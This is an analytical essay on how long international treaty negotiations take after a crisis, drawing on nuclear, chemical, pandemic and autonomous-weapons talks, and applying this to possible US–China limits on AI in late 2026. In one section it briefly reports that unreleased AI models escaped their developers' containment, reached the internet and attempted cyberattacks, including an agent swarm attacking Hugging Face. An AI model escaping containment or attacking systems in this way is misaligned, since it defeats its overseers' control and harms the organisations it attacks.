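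The consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", in a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the major areas of atomic energy. According to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's information office, the authority would control the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. It would also do its own research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants feared that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

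Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March 1946. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position at the UN. On 14 June Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). His plan kept the authority proposed in the report but added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

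Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. He proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls separately. At the end of December the commission endorsed the main American ideas by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

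Both governments had reason to be afraid, but a government that fears a rival's weapon can build its own instead of agreeing to a treaty. Stalin set up a crash programme to do so two weeks after Hiroshima. Each of the two plans would also have required one side to take the risk it feared most. The Baruch plan would have let foreigners survey Soviet uranium and take over Soviet plants while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs under the Gromyko plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making any.

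American officials also disagreed about how much time they had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years. If he was right, the United States could hold out for good terms. Bush and Conant's estimate proved much closer to the truth, but it was only a forecast, and a government that wanted to believe in a long monopoly could rely on Groves's instead.

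Historians still argue over whether the two sides missed a real opportunity. A more generous American offer might have prolonged the talks, but given Stalin's programme and his secrecy, it probably would not have produced a treaty. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, written as the United States prepared for SALT II, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are more sceptical. They conclude that radical schemes can gain broad support when a technology is existentially dangerous, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

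They also explain why such schemes became official policy. The bomb was so disruptive, and international politics already in such crisis, that ideas that would normally have seemed naive became respectable. This explains well why Baruch's speech came so soon, ten months after Hiroshima. Proposing international control was much easier for a government than accepting it on a rival's terms. Governments in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the dangers of future technologies may not be so visible before anyone tries to control them.

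### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign

After COVID-19 had harmed almost every country, more than 20 national leaders joined the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) on 30 March 2021 in calling for a pandemic treaty. The WHO's members agreed that December to negotiate one, but missed their first deadline, in May 2024. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left out an annex on sharing pathogens. The agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex.

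| Clock starts | Date | Time to adoption | Time without signature, to end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO declares an emergency | 30 January 2020 | Nearly 5 years 4 months | 6 years 10 months |
| Leaders call for a treaty | 30 March 2021 | Nearly 4 years 2 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Members agree to negotiate | 1 December 2021 | Nearly 3 years 6 months | 5 years |

The agreement was adopted about four years after the leaders' call, close to Guest's estimate for AI, but the negotiation is unfinished if signature is the end point.

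WHO members gave themselves a year to write the annex and missed that deadline, according to EU Reporter's *‘Last piece of the puzzle’ in the WHO pandemic agreement delayed* (2026). They then extended it to May 2027, or earlier if they called a special session in 2026. The agreement will open for signature after the annex is adopted, according to the text of that decision quoted by the advocacy group Third World Network. When their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, members were still aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they meet that date and start signing at once, they will be signing more than six years after the leaders' call.

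Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return they would get a fair share of the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Many developing countries want anyone who uses the system to sign an enforceable contract with the WHO. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access to the sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would make it hard for the WHO to establish that a company owes anyone vaccines, but the usual argument for it is that registration would slow down research in an emergency.

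Negotiators were also still arguing over which laboratories and databases should take part, and over the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". The WHO's director general kept telling them that the next pandemic was a matter of "when, not if". Yet after the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. He was writing for Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' case, but the delegations' reasoning makes sense. A country that shared its samples during COVID-19 and then waited for vaccines has good reason to prefer a late annex to a bad one.

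SARS, a much smaller outbreak, had led to a faster agreement. The respiratory disease spread from southern China and killed fewer than 800 people. The WHO issued a global alert in March 2003, and its members adopted revised International Health Regulations in May 2005, two years and two months later. The regulations require countries to report outbreaks that could spread abroad and to maintain the means to detect them.

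The members had already decided in 1995 to revise the old regulations, so SARS sped up existing work, as Chernobyl did with the accident guidelines. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline, which removes the wait for signatures and ratifications. They also did not settle who would get vaccines. After COVID-19, members used the same procedure to amend the regulations. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, almost a year before the Pandemic Agreement, and the amendments entered into force in September 2025. The difference in what governments had to give one another better explains which agreement came sooner. The severity of the alarm can't explain it, because COVID-19 was far worse than SARS.

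### Talks that ran for years

Talks without a generally recognised trigger can also drag on or collapse. In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in Vienna over cuts to their armies in Central Europe. They never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there, and closed the talks in February 1989 without a treaty. The next month they opened new talks on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons across a much larger area, and signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe 20 months later.

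Gorbachev had announced large cuts to his own forces in December 1988, which made the second negotiation far easier. A list of signed treaties would show only the 20 months that negotiation took, but the two sets of talks took 17 years if counted as one effort.

The Conference on Disarmament agreed in March 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. More than 31 years later, it has made almost no progress. Pakistan has used the consensus rule to block the talks since 2009, because a ban that ignored existing stocks would leave it permanently behind India. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union had a similar objection to stopping its nuclear work.

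Negotiators also spent six and a half years on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected their draft, saying that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of its own biodefence programme. That autumn someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Americans were more frightened of biological weapons than they had been for decades, but their government did not return to the draft, and in December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The attacks gave the government a reason to spend more on biodefence, which it wanted to keep inspectors away from.

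Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, are the closest of these cases to AI. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026) under a 1980 convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A review conference in December 2021 agreed only to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021). A group of government experts began to work out the elements of a possible agreement in 2023 and reached consensus on them on the night of 4 September 2026 (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

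That left the next review conference, in Geneva in November 2026, to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution at the UN calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both governments say existing law is enough.

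The conference ended early on 21 November by giving the experts two more years. They are to develop an "instrument" and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

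Governments achieved more than they had in 2021, since the experts now have to write an agreement rather than only discuss one. But after 12 years, governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. No single disaster has served as a trigger, and formal treaty talks have not begun, so two of the usual starting points for measuring how long a treaty takes are missing.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take it to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. Campaigners against landmines took a similar route after states failed in May 1996 to agree on a full ban under the same 1980 convention. That October Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They signed 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also come sooner this way and leave out the governments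 developing the most advanced ones.

### What an average of signed treaties leaves out

None of these six negotiations had produced a signed treaty by the end of November 2026.

| Talks | Clock starts | Outcome | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | January 1946 | Deadlock, July 1949 | 3 years 6 months |
| Armies in Central Europe | October 1973 | Closed, February 1989 | 15 years 3 months |
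| Biological inspections | January 1995 | American rejection, July 2001 | 6 years 6 months |
| Fissile material | March 1995 | Open | 31 years 8 months |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | Open | 12 years 6 months |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | Adopted, not yet open for signature | 5 years |

Statisticians call cases like the last three *censored*, meaning that we know how long they have lasted so far but not when or whether they will end. Leaving such cases out makes success look more likely than it is, as the example of ten invented crises in the opening section showed.

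In another hypothetical set of ten negotiations, governments sign six treaties, after 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the other four negotiations remain open after ten years. The signed treaties take three years on average. Governments finish five of the six within four years, but those five are only half of the ten negotiations.

Nobody can calculate the average for all ten yet. Even if governments signed the remaining four treaties today, the average would be 5.8 years ((18 + 40) ÷ 10), nearly double the average for the first six. If one of the four never ends in a treaty, the ten have no meaningful average. The share of negotiations that had succeeded by a given date is more useful to a forecaster.

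The mistake of studying only signed treaties gets worse once a negotiation is under way. After three years, six of the ten negotiations are still open, and governments sign two of those six treaties in the next two years, so the chance of success in that period is one in three. A forecaster who made this mistake would see only two negotiations still open after three years, both ending in a signed treaty by year five, and would conclude that success was certain.

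Real records include talks that began recently, and it would be unfair to count those as failures. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each case only for as long as someone has observed it. The share still unsigned after time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one term for each time up to t at which governments signed something. Here n is the number of negotiations still open and under observation just before that time, and d is the number signed then.

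Suppose two of the four open negotiations began only two and a half years ago. The first two signings leave 80 percent unsigned (9/10 × 8/9). The two recent negotiations have not reached year three, so only six are still open just before that point. Governments then sign two of the six, which leaves 53 percent unsigned (0.8 × 4/6), and one of the remaining four at year four, which leaves 40 percent. The chance of a treaty within four years is therefore 60 percent. Counting the two recent negotiations as failures would give 50 percent, and dropping them would give 63 percent.

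The method assumes that new talks will go much as older ones did, which is doubtful if relations between the great powers have changed. Forecasters should also treat abandoned talks differently from ongoing ones. After the United States rejected the inspection rules for biological weapons, negotiators could no longer finish them, so forecasters should count that case as a negotiation that never produced a treaty.

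Applying this method properly to arms control requires a list of every serious attempt, including the failures. Adding the six negotiations above to the treaties in earlier sections would not give a success rate, because the six were chosen for having failed or stalled. Guest found no good data on success rates either, so his 40 percent is a judgement. His four-year estimate covers only talks that would eventually succeed, so a stalled negotiation can lower the 40 percent but cannot lengthen the four years.

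Alarm may also increase the number of failures. Frightened governments will start talks they would otherwise have considered hopeless, as they did in 1946, and some of those talks will fail. The success rate of talks begun in calmer times could therefore overstate the chance of success in a crisis.

Guest's numbers give a rough idea of how far expectations should fall as a negotiation drags on. Suppose 40 of 100 crises lead to a treaty eventually, half of them within four years. If the other 60 look much the same from outside, then after four years 80 cases remain unsigned, and 20 of those will still end in a treaty. The chance of eventual success has fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent.

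## How far fear of catastrophe shortens negotiation

Guest cut his estimate mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the governments in his reference classes. He couldn't tell from his data how much faster, because he measured none of his durations from an alarming event. The treaties in the earlier sections allow a rough test.

The table lists seven of these agreements, each with a late trigger from the years just before the agreement and an earlier date from which a historian could also start counting. The number after each date is how many years passed before signature, or before adoption for the pandemic agreement, which states can't sign yet.

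| Case | Early trigger | Late trigger | Talks begin | Signature | Key parties | Existing text | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident conventions | Three Mile Island, March 1979: 7.5 | Chernobyl, April 1986: 0.4 | July 1986: 0.2 | September 1986 | 62 states | IAEA guidelines | No inspectors |
| Test ban | Castle Bravo, March 1954: 9.4 | Cuban crisis, October 1962: 0.8 | October 1958: 4.8 | August 1963 | 3 | Western draft | Sensors outside the country |
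| Montreal Protocol | CFC paper, June 1974: 13.2 | Ozone hole, May 1985: 2.3 | December 1986: 0.8 | September 1987 | United States, European Community | Draft in its fifth revision | Factory and customs records |
| Non-proliferation | Irish proposal, October 1958: 9.7 | China's test, October 1964: 3.7 | 1965: about 3 | July 1968 | United States, Soviet Union | UN resolution | Inspectors, with rules written later |
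| INF | SS-20 missiles, 1976: about 11 | Able Archer, November 1983: 4.1 | November 1981: 6.0 | December 1987 | 2 | None | Inspectors at listed sites |
| Chemical weapons | Work in Geneva, March 1980: 12.8 | Halabja, March 1988: 4.8 | 1983: about 10 | January 1993 | 39 states | Rolling text from 1984 | Inspectors, some at short notice |
| Pandemic agreement | SARS, March 2003: 22.2 | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020: 5.3 | December 2021: 3.5 | None (adopted May 2025) | WHO members | Health regulations | No inspectors |

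No earlier alarm stands out for the non-proliferation treaty or the chemical convention, so their early dates mark the start of diplomatic work.

The median time is 3.7 years from the late triggers, close to Guest's four, and about 11 years from the early ones. Measuring from the early triggers therefore roughly triples the median, a much larger effect than Guest expected fear to have.

Late triggers fit his question better, because he starts the clock only when concern is high enough to make extreme measures possible. But historians can identify the last alarm before a treaty only because they know when the treaty came. In 1979 nobody could tell whether Three Mile Island would lead to a convention or governments would wait for a worse accident. Anyone who starts the clock at an AI incident today also can't tell whether it will be the last one before a treaty.

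The table also shows that delegations were already negotiating the test ban, the INF treaty and the chemical convention when the late trigger came. In the other four cases, formal talks on the text began about three months after Chernobyl, within about a year of China's test, 19 months after the report of the ozone hole, and 22 months after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. Guest expected this lag to last only months, but two of the four cases suggest that it could easily last a year and a half.

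### Two curves for the same question

Guest had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. On such a curve, talks are as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it. The chance of a signature within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where m is the median, σ sets the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of four years and 5 percent of cases beyond each end of the range from two to eight, σ is ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42.

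This curve gives a 5 percent chance of signature within two years and about a 0.05 percent chance within one. Yet two of the seven agreements took less than a year. If the seven were a fair sample from Guest's curve, the chance of two or more being that fast would be roughly one in 200,000. His two-year limit is more plausible, since two or more of seven cases would fall below it by luck about 4 percent of the time. The main problem is the curve's near-zero probability of an agreement within a year.

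A wider curve, with a median of two years and a 90 percent range from eight months to six years (σ of about 0.67), is a useful check. The two-year median is close to the geometric mean of the seven spans, 2.2 years, which is the usual estimate of a lognormal median.

| Signed within | Guest's curve | Wider curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% | 15% |
| 2 years | 5% | 50% |
| 3 years | 25% | 73% |
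| 4 years | 50% | 85% |
| 6 years | 83% | 95% |
| 8 years | 95% | 98% |

Both curves assume that the talks eventually succeed. With Guest's 40 percent chance of success, the wider curve raises the chance of a signed agreement within two years of the alarm from 2 to 20 percent. Changing the curve cannot raise this chance above 40 percent.

Seven hand-picked cases don't justify replacing Guest's curve with the wider one. All seven ended with an agreed text, so the set leaves out the deadlocks described in the previous section. It also leaves out other agreements that followed an alarm. Adding the hotline (0.6 years), the health regulations after SARS (2.2), the climate framework convention (3.9) and the nuclear safety convention (8.4) leaves the median at 3.7 years. But three of the resulting 11 agreements took less than a year and one took more than eight. The median looks fairly stable, while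 Guest's range looks too narrow at both ends.

Some of the late triggers are also doubtful, since Able Archer and Halabja seem to have had little effect on the talks that followed. Counting from President Bush's concessions in May 1991 instead of from Halabja would shorten the Chemical Weapons Convention's time from 4.8 years to 1.7.

The cases also differ too much for one smooth curve to describe them well. Negotiators had drafted most of the text of the two fastest agreements before the alarm, and neither agreement needed inspectors. The three that provided for inspectors took 3.7, 4.1 and 4.8 years, and Guest's proposed AI agreement would need inspectors too. Four years still looks like a reasonable central estimate for such an agreement, although three cases are too few to show how much the time might vary.

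Nobody can observe how long the same governments would have taken without the alarm. The closest substitute is to compare the same talks before and after it. This is possible for the nuclear accident conventions, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of fear because negotiators could draw on guidelines written before Chernobyl.

### What fear changes in the bargaining

Fearon's theory that states hold out for better terms includes a formula that shows what fear would have to change. Two states can sign either of two deals. One gives the first state a share x of the yearly benefits, and the other gives it a smaller share y. The second state gets the rest. Each state also bears a yearly cost while they have no agreement, c₁ for the first and c₂ for the second, and both discount future benefits at a yearly rate r. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

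T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 percent. If an alarm doubled both costs to 10, the expected delay would fall to six months and the chance of agreement within a year would rise to 86 percent.

An alarm that frightens only one government is less helpful. In another version of the model, each state knows its own loss from having no deal but not its rival's. The losses lie between 1 and 2. At the same discount rate, a state with a loss of 2 gives in immediately, one with a loss of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a loss of 1.2 for about 11. The calmer government therefore tends to get the terms it wants. By holding out, a government also convinces its rival that it can wait, so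 even a frightened leader has some reason to look calm.

Fear may also raise the discount rate, r. A leader who thinks a catastrophe is likely within ten years has less reason to fight over benefits in year 30. A higher r shortens the bargaining, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce. In Fearon's model, an agreement holds only if r multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating stays below a certain limit. If r doubles, the parties have to detect cheating in half the time.

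The worse it would be to have no agreement, the higher that limit is and the easier it is to deter cheating. Two equally frightened leaders may therefore differ in how well they can cooperate. Dread of a world without the agreement and a belief that little time is left both make a leader bargain faster, but the dread also gives more reason to comply, while the belief may make cheating more tempting.

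Fear can save time in ways the formula leaves out. It gets the attention of leaders, who can overrule officials who prefer delay. Eisenhower hesitated to overrule them after Castle Bravo, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev took up the test ban in personal letters after the Cuban missile crisis. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) attributes the length and failure of the talks on armies in Central Europe partly to a lack of high-level interest and of a strong sense of threat. The proposals would also have done little about whatever threat there was, so fear alone might not have saved the talks.

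An alarm can also give leaders an excuse to drop a public demand. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model negotiators who announce in advance that they will reject any share below a certain minimum. Such commitments sometimes fail because events undermine the reason for them. Bush's concessions on chemical weapons after the Gulf War look like an example, because he could present them as a response to new circumstances.

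Frightened governments may also accept less ambitious treaties. The test ban did not cover underground explosions, and the accident conventions did not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Nelson's study of 43 negotiations, including failed ones, found that modest aims let governments agree more quickly but produced less durable agreements.

Fear can also make aims more ambitious. Nelson thinks "doomsday" scenarios largely motivated the extreme proposals that Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged at Reykjavik. They left without an agreement, which she attributes to the dispute over missile defence, lingering suspicion, and different views of how much the agreement should cover. Governments that want to remove the whole danger at once may need longer to agree than those that would accept a small reduction.

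Governments can also save time by making a less formal agreement. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that they choose informal deals to agree quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and keep the freedom to change or abandon the terms. Even a confrontation as serious as the Cuban missile crisis ended with an informal agreement.

The disadvantage of an informal agreement is that nobody can be sure how firm the promise is. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" SALT II, which had never entered into force, as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Reagan administration argued over this policy for another year before the president publicly endorsed it, and he continued to criticise the treaty. Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas, so it is hard to say how much time an informal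 agreement would save on average.

### How fear can delay or prevent an agreement

Governments can respond to fear by arming, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. This is economically odd, because an arms race is expensive and both sides could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance with fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't agree, because a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying.

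One explanation for why arms-control talks fail is that inspectors looking for cheating also learn things that would help an enemy. If one side needs more access to catch cheating than the other can safely give, they can't agree.

Fear of a rival makes it harder to agree on access for inspectors. A government demands more access if cheating could quickly give its opponent a decisive weapon, and it grants less if it expects an attack. Fear of a shared catastrophe has the opposite effect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the more each side would lose without a deal, the more reason it has to comply, so less access is enough.

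Coe and Vaynman use Iraq in the 1990s as an example of two governments that were both afraid and failed to reach an agreement that would have left both better off. The United States feared that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it kept demanding more access. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the office that protected him. According to Coe and Vaynman, he was worried about American attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

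The superpowers negotiated more successfully when they feared the same thing. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control as one tool to prevent war and to counter challenges to their joint dominance that both thought dangerous. China's bomb fits that description, and it helped bring Washington and Moscow together on the non-proliferation treaty. An AI system that neither government could control might be a similar shared danger. But if each government mainly feared that the other would control such a system first, that fear would be closer to the kind that drives an arms race.

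A worldwide alarm can also bring more governments into the talks. Miettinen and Vanberg find that under a unanimity rule, costly delay is always a possible outcome and gets worse as the number of parties grows. In their model, the problem disappears if an agreement needs the consent of all but one party, because each party then has to compete for a place in the majority. That remedy has limited value in arms control, because a majority that adopts a treaty without the United States or China can't make either of them stop building what the treaty bans.

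Häge, in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, simulated governments that form coalitions to avoid being outvoted. Talks took longer with more negotiators and less time when the negotiators were more impatient, for instance because of a deadline or a shared sense of urgency. The distance between their starting positions made surprisingly little difference. Lechner and Wüthrich found much the same in real trade talks, but the studies of European law-making that Häge reviews found that disagreement between governments slows decisions and that majority voting speeds them up.

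Urgency doesn't last, and an alarm rarely comes with a binding deadline. The WHO's members set their own deadlines after COVID-19 and missed them, as trade negotiators often had. Of the 11 agreements counted above, three took less than ten months, and the other eight took at least two years. Governments may either finish while they are still frightened or go back to ordinary bargaining. Or the three fastest agreements may have been quick only because they required very little of governments.

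Some delay is sensible. Guest allows for leaders who want to learn which measures work before they commit, and Fearon lists scientific disagreement, complexity and the need to build support at home among the causes of delay that his model leaves out. A frightened leader can gather support faster, but scientists still have to work out which training runs are dangerous. Fearon expects leaders who doubt they could enforce any agreement to discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague, or not bargain at all, so an agreement signed soon after an alarm may settle very little.

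### Which part of the delay to shorten

Because fear affects some causes of delay and not others, a forecaster shouldn't take the same percentage off the whole negotiation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, separates the technical problem of proving compliance from the question of why adversaries negotiate at all. A similar distinction gives a simple rule:

T = f × (L + D) + V

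L is the time before talks begin, D is the time lost to political deadlock, and V is the time needed for technical work on verification. The factor f is the fraction of D that remains after the effect of fear. It is 1 if fear changes nothing and 0.5 if fear halves the delay.

The INF talks show why V should stay outside the brackets. Coe and Vaynman report that arguments over verification continued to the end and delayed the treaty after the two sides had agreed on what to limit. American officials needed to check whether missiles leaving a factory were of the banned type without learning technical details of the other missiles made there, and they came up with a sensor that could do this. Leaders can order engineers to work faster, but they still have to wait for a method that both militaries can accept.

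Some arguments about inspection are not technical. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and they overruled the generals. The delay before that decision belongs in D. V should be measured from when both governments have accepted inspection in principle. After that, the model safeguards agreement took nine months and the INF Treaty took 14, though the dispute over missile defence accounted for some of that time. About a year is therefore a reasonable minimum for V if nobody has prepared the rules in advance.

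To illustrate the rule with an invented breakdown, suppose Guest's unadjusted figure of about five years consists of six months before talks, two and a half years of deadlock and two years of verification work. If fear halves the three years of political delay but not the verification work, the total falls to three and a half years. Halving all five years would give two and a half, which is too optimistic. If researchers and diplomats had also done three quarters of the verification work before the alarm, the total would fall to two years.

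| | Fear has no effect | Fear halves political delay |
|---|---|---|
| Verification work still to do | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Three quarters done beforehand | 3.5 years | 2 years |

With these numbers, preparation saves as much time as fear does, and people can prepare without waiting for an alarm. The history of missile limits supports this. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had by then become good enough to check the limits. The rule overstates the total time if technical teams work while politicians are still arguing, because the two delays then overlap.

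The hardest number to choose is f. The accident conventions suggest a value well below 0.5, while the chemical talks after Halabja suggest 1. It makes sense to calculate the total with both 0.5 and 1, and to rely on the lower value only if the main governments fear the danger about equally. If they fear each other more than the danger, f could be greater than 1, because each may spend the first years after the alarm trying to get ahead.

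## How long an AI agreement might take from late 2026

By late 2026 the United States and China were discussing the risks of AI, but not limits on building it. The talks moved fast in September. Around the 19th, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York before a summit between the two presidents. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, the US proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

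Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi had accepted the idea. The White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised that the dialogue would next meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, its spokesman said that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

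On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover, among other topics, how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. News accounts of that meeting don't mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place.

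The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change of tone, since he had long insisted that regulation would help China win the race, but he gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two countries had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. VOA later reported that this time neither government put the promise in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would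 check.

Trump ruled out slowing AI development in September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi was less blunt, calling in Shenzhen for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China's current five-year plan includes the goal to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary pause.

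### Whether the alarm has already come

Guest's timeline starts at a risk awareness moment, and the summer of 2026 arguably qualifies. Several unreleased models escaped the closed environments where companies kept them, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development (Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*).

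In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans could lose control to superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Governments may have been closer to agreement than their rivalry suggests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published about a week before the Hugging Face attack, argued that the major powers were starting to agree about the most catastrophic risks.

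The two governments' actions since then suggest the opposite. The United States proposed an international monopoly over atomic energy in 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, whereas in 2026 Washington and Beijing offered talks, a channel and a promise about military operations, none of which would slow any training run. Trump still calls the technology "almost completely good". KJZZ reported after the midterm elections that American voters had turned against unlimited construction of data centres, but many of the complaints are about noise and the environment.

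Company leaders and a few legislators have probably had their risk awareness moment, but the people who run the two governments probably haven't. The best evidence that they have is Trump's announcement of guardrails, which would be much stronger evidence if he attached a proposal to it.

It is hard to tell at the time whether a risk awareness moment has begun. In 2023 a forecaster in Bristol estimated a 44 percent chance that American policy elites were already having one, and put the chance for China above half. More than three years later, neither government has accepted a limit on training. The forecaster could still be right, because Guest's definition requires only that extreme measures become possible. Anyone who counts from September 2026 is therefore assuming that the moment has begun, which later events may never clearly confirm.

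### Between a channel and a limit

The incident channel belongs with the quick agreements in this history, such as the 1963 hotline. It needs no inspectors and doesn't limit what each country can build. War on the Rocks classes it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. About ten weeks passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the September announcement. That is half the time governments took to write the accident conventions after Chernobyl, but in 2026 they only announced a plan.

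These measures can stay useful for decades. In October 2016 President Obama used the line to Moscow, set up in 1963 for other purposes, to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. But these measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

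A limit on training would be a different kind of agreement, and a full draft of one already exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model.

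| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper threshold is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ calculations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, so developers could keep using that model but could not train another on the same scale. Members would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold and break the approval rule in about a week. It would take about two years to reach the upper threshold and break the ban.

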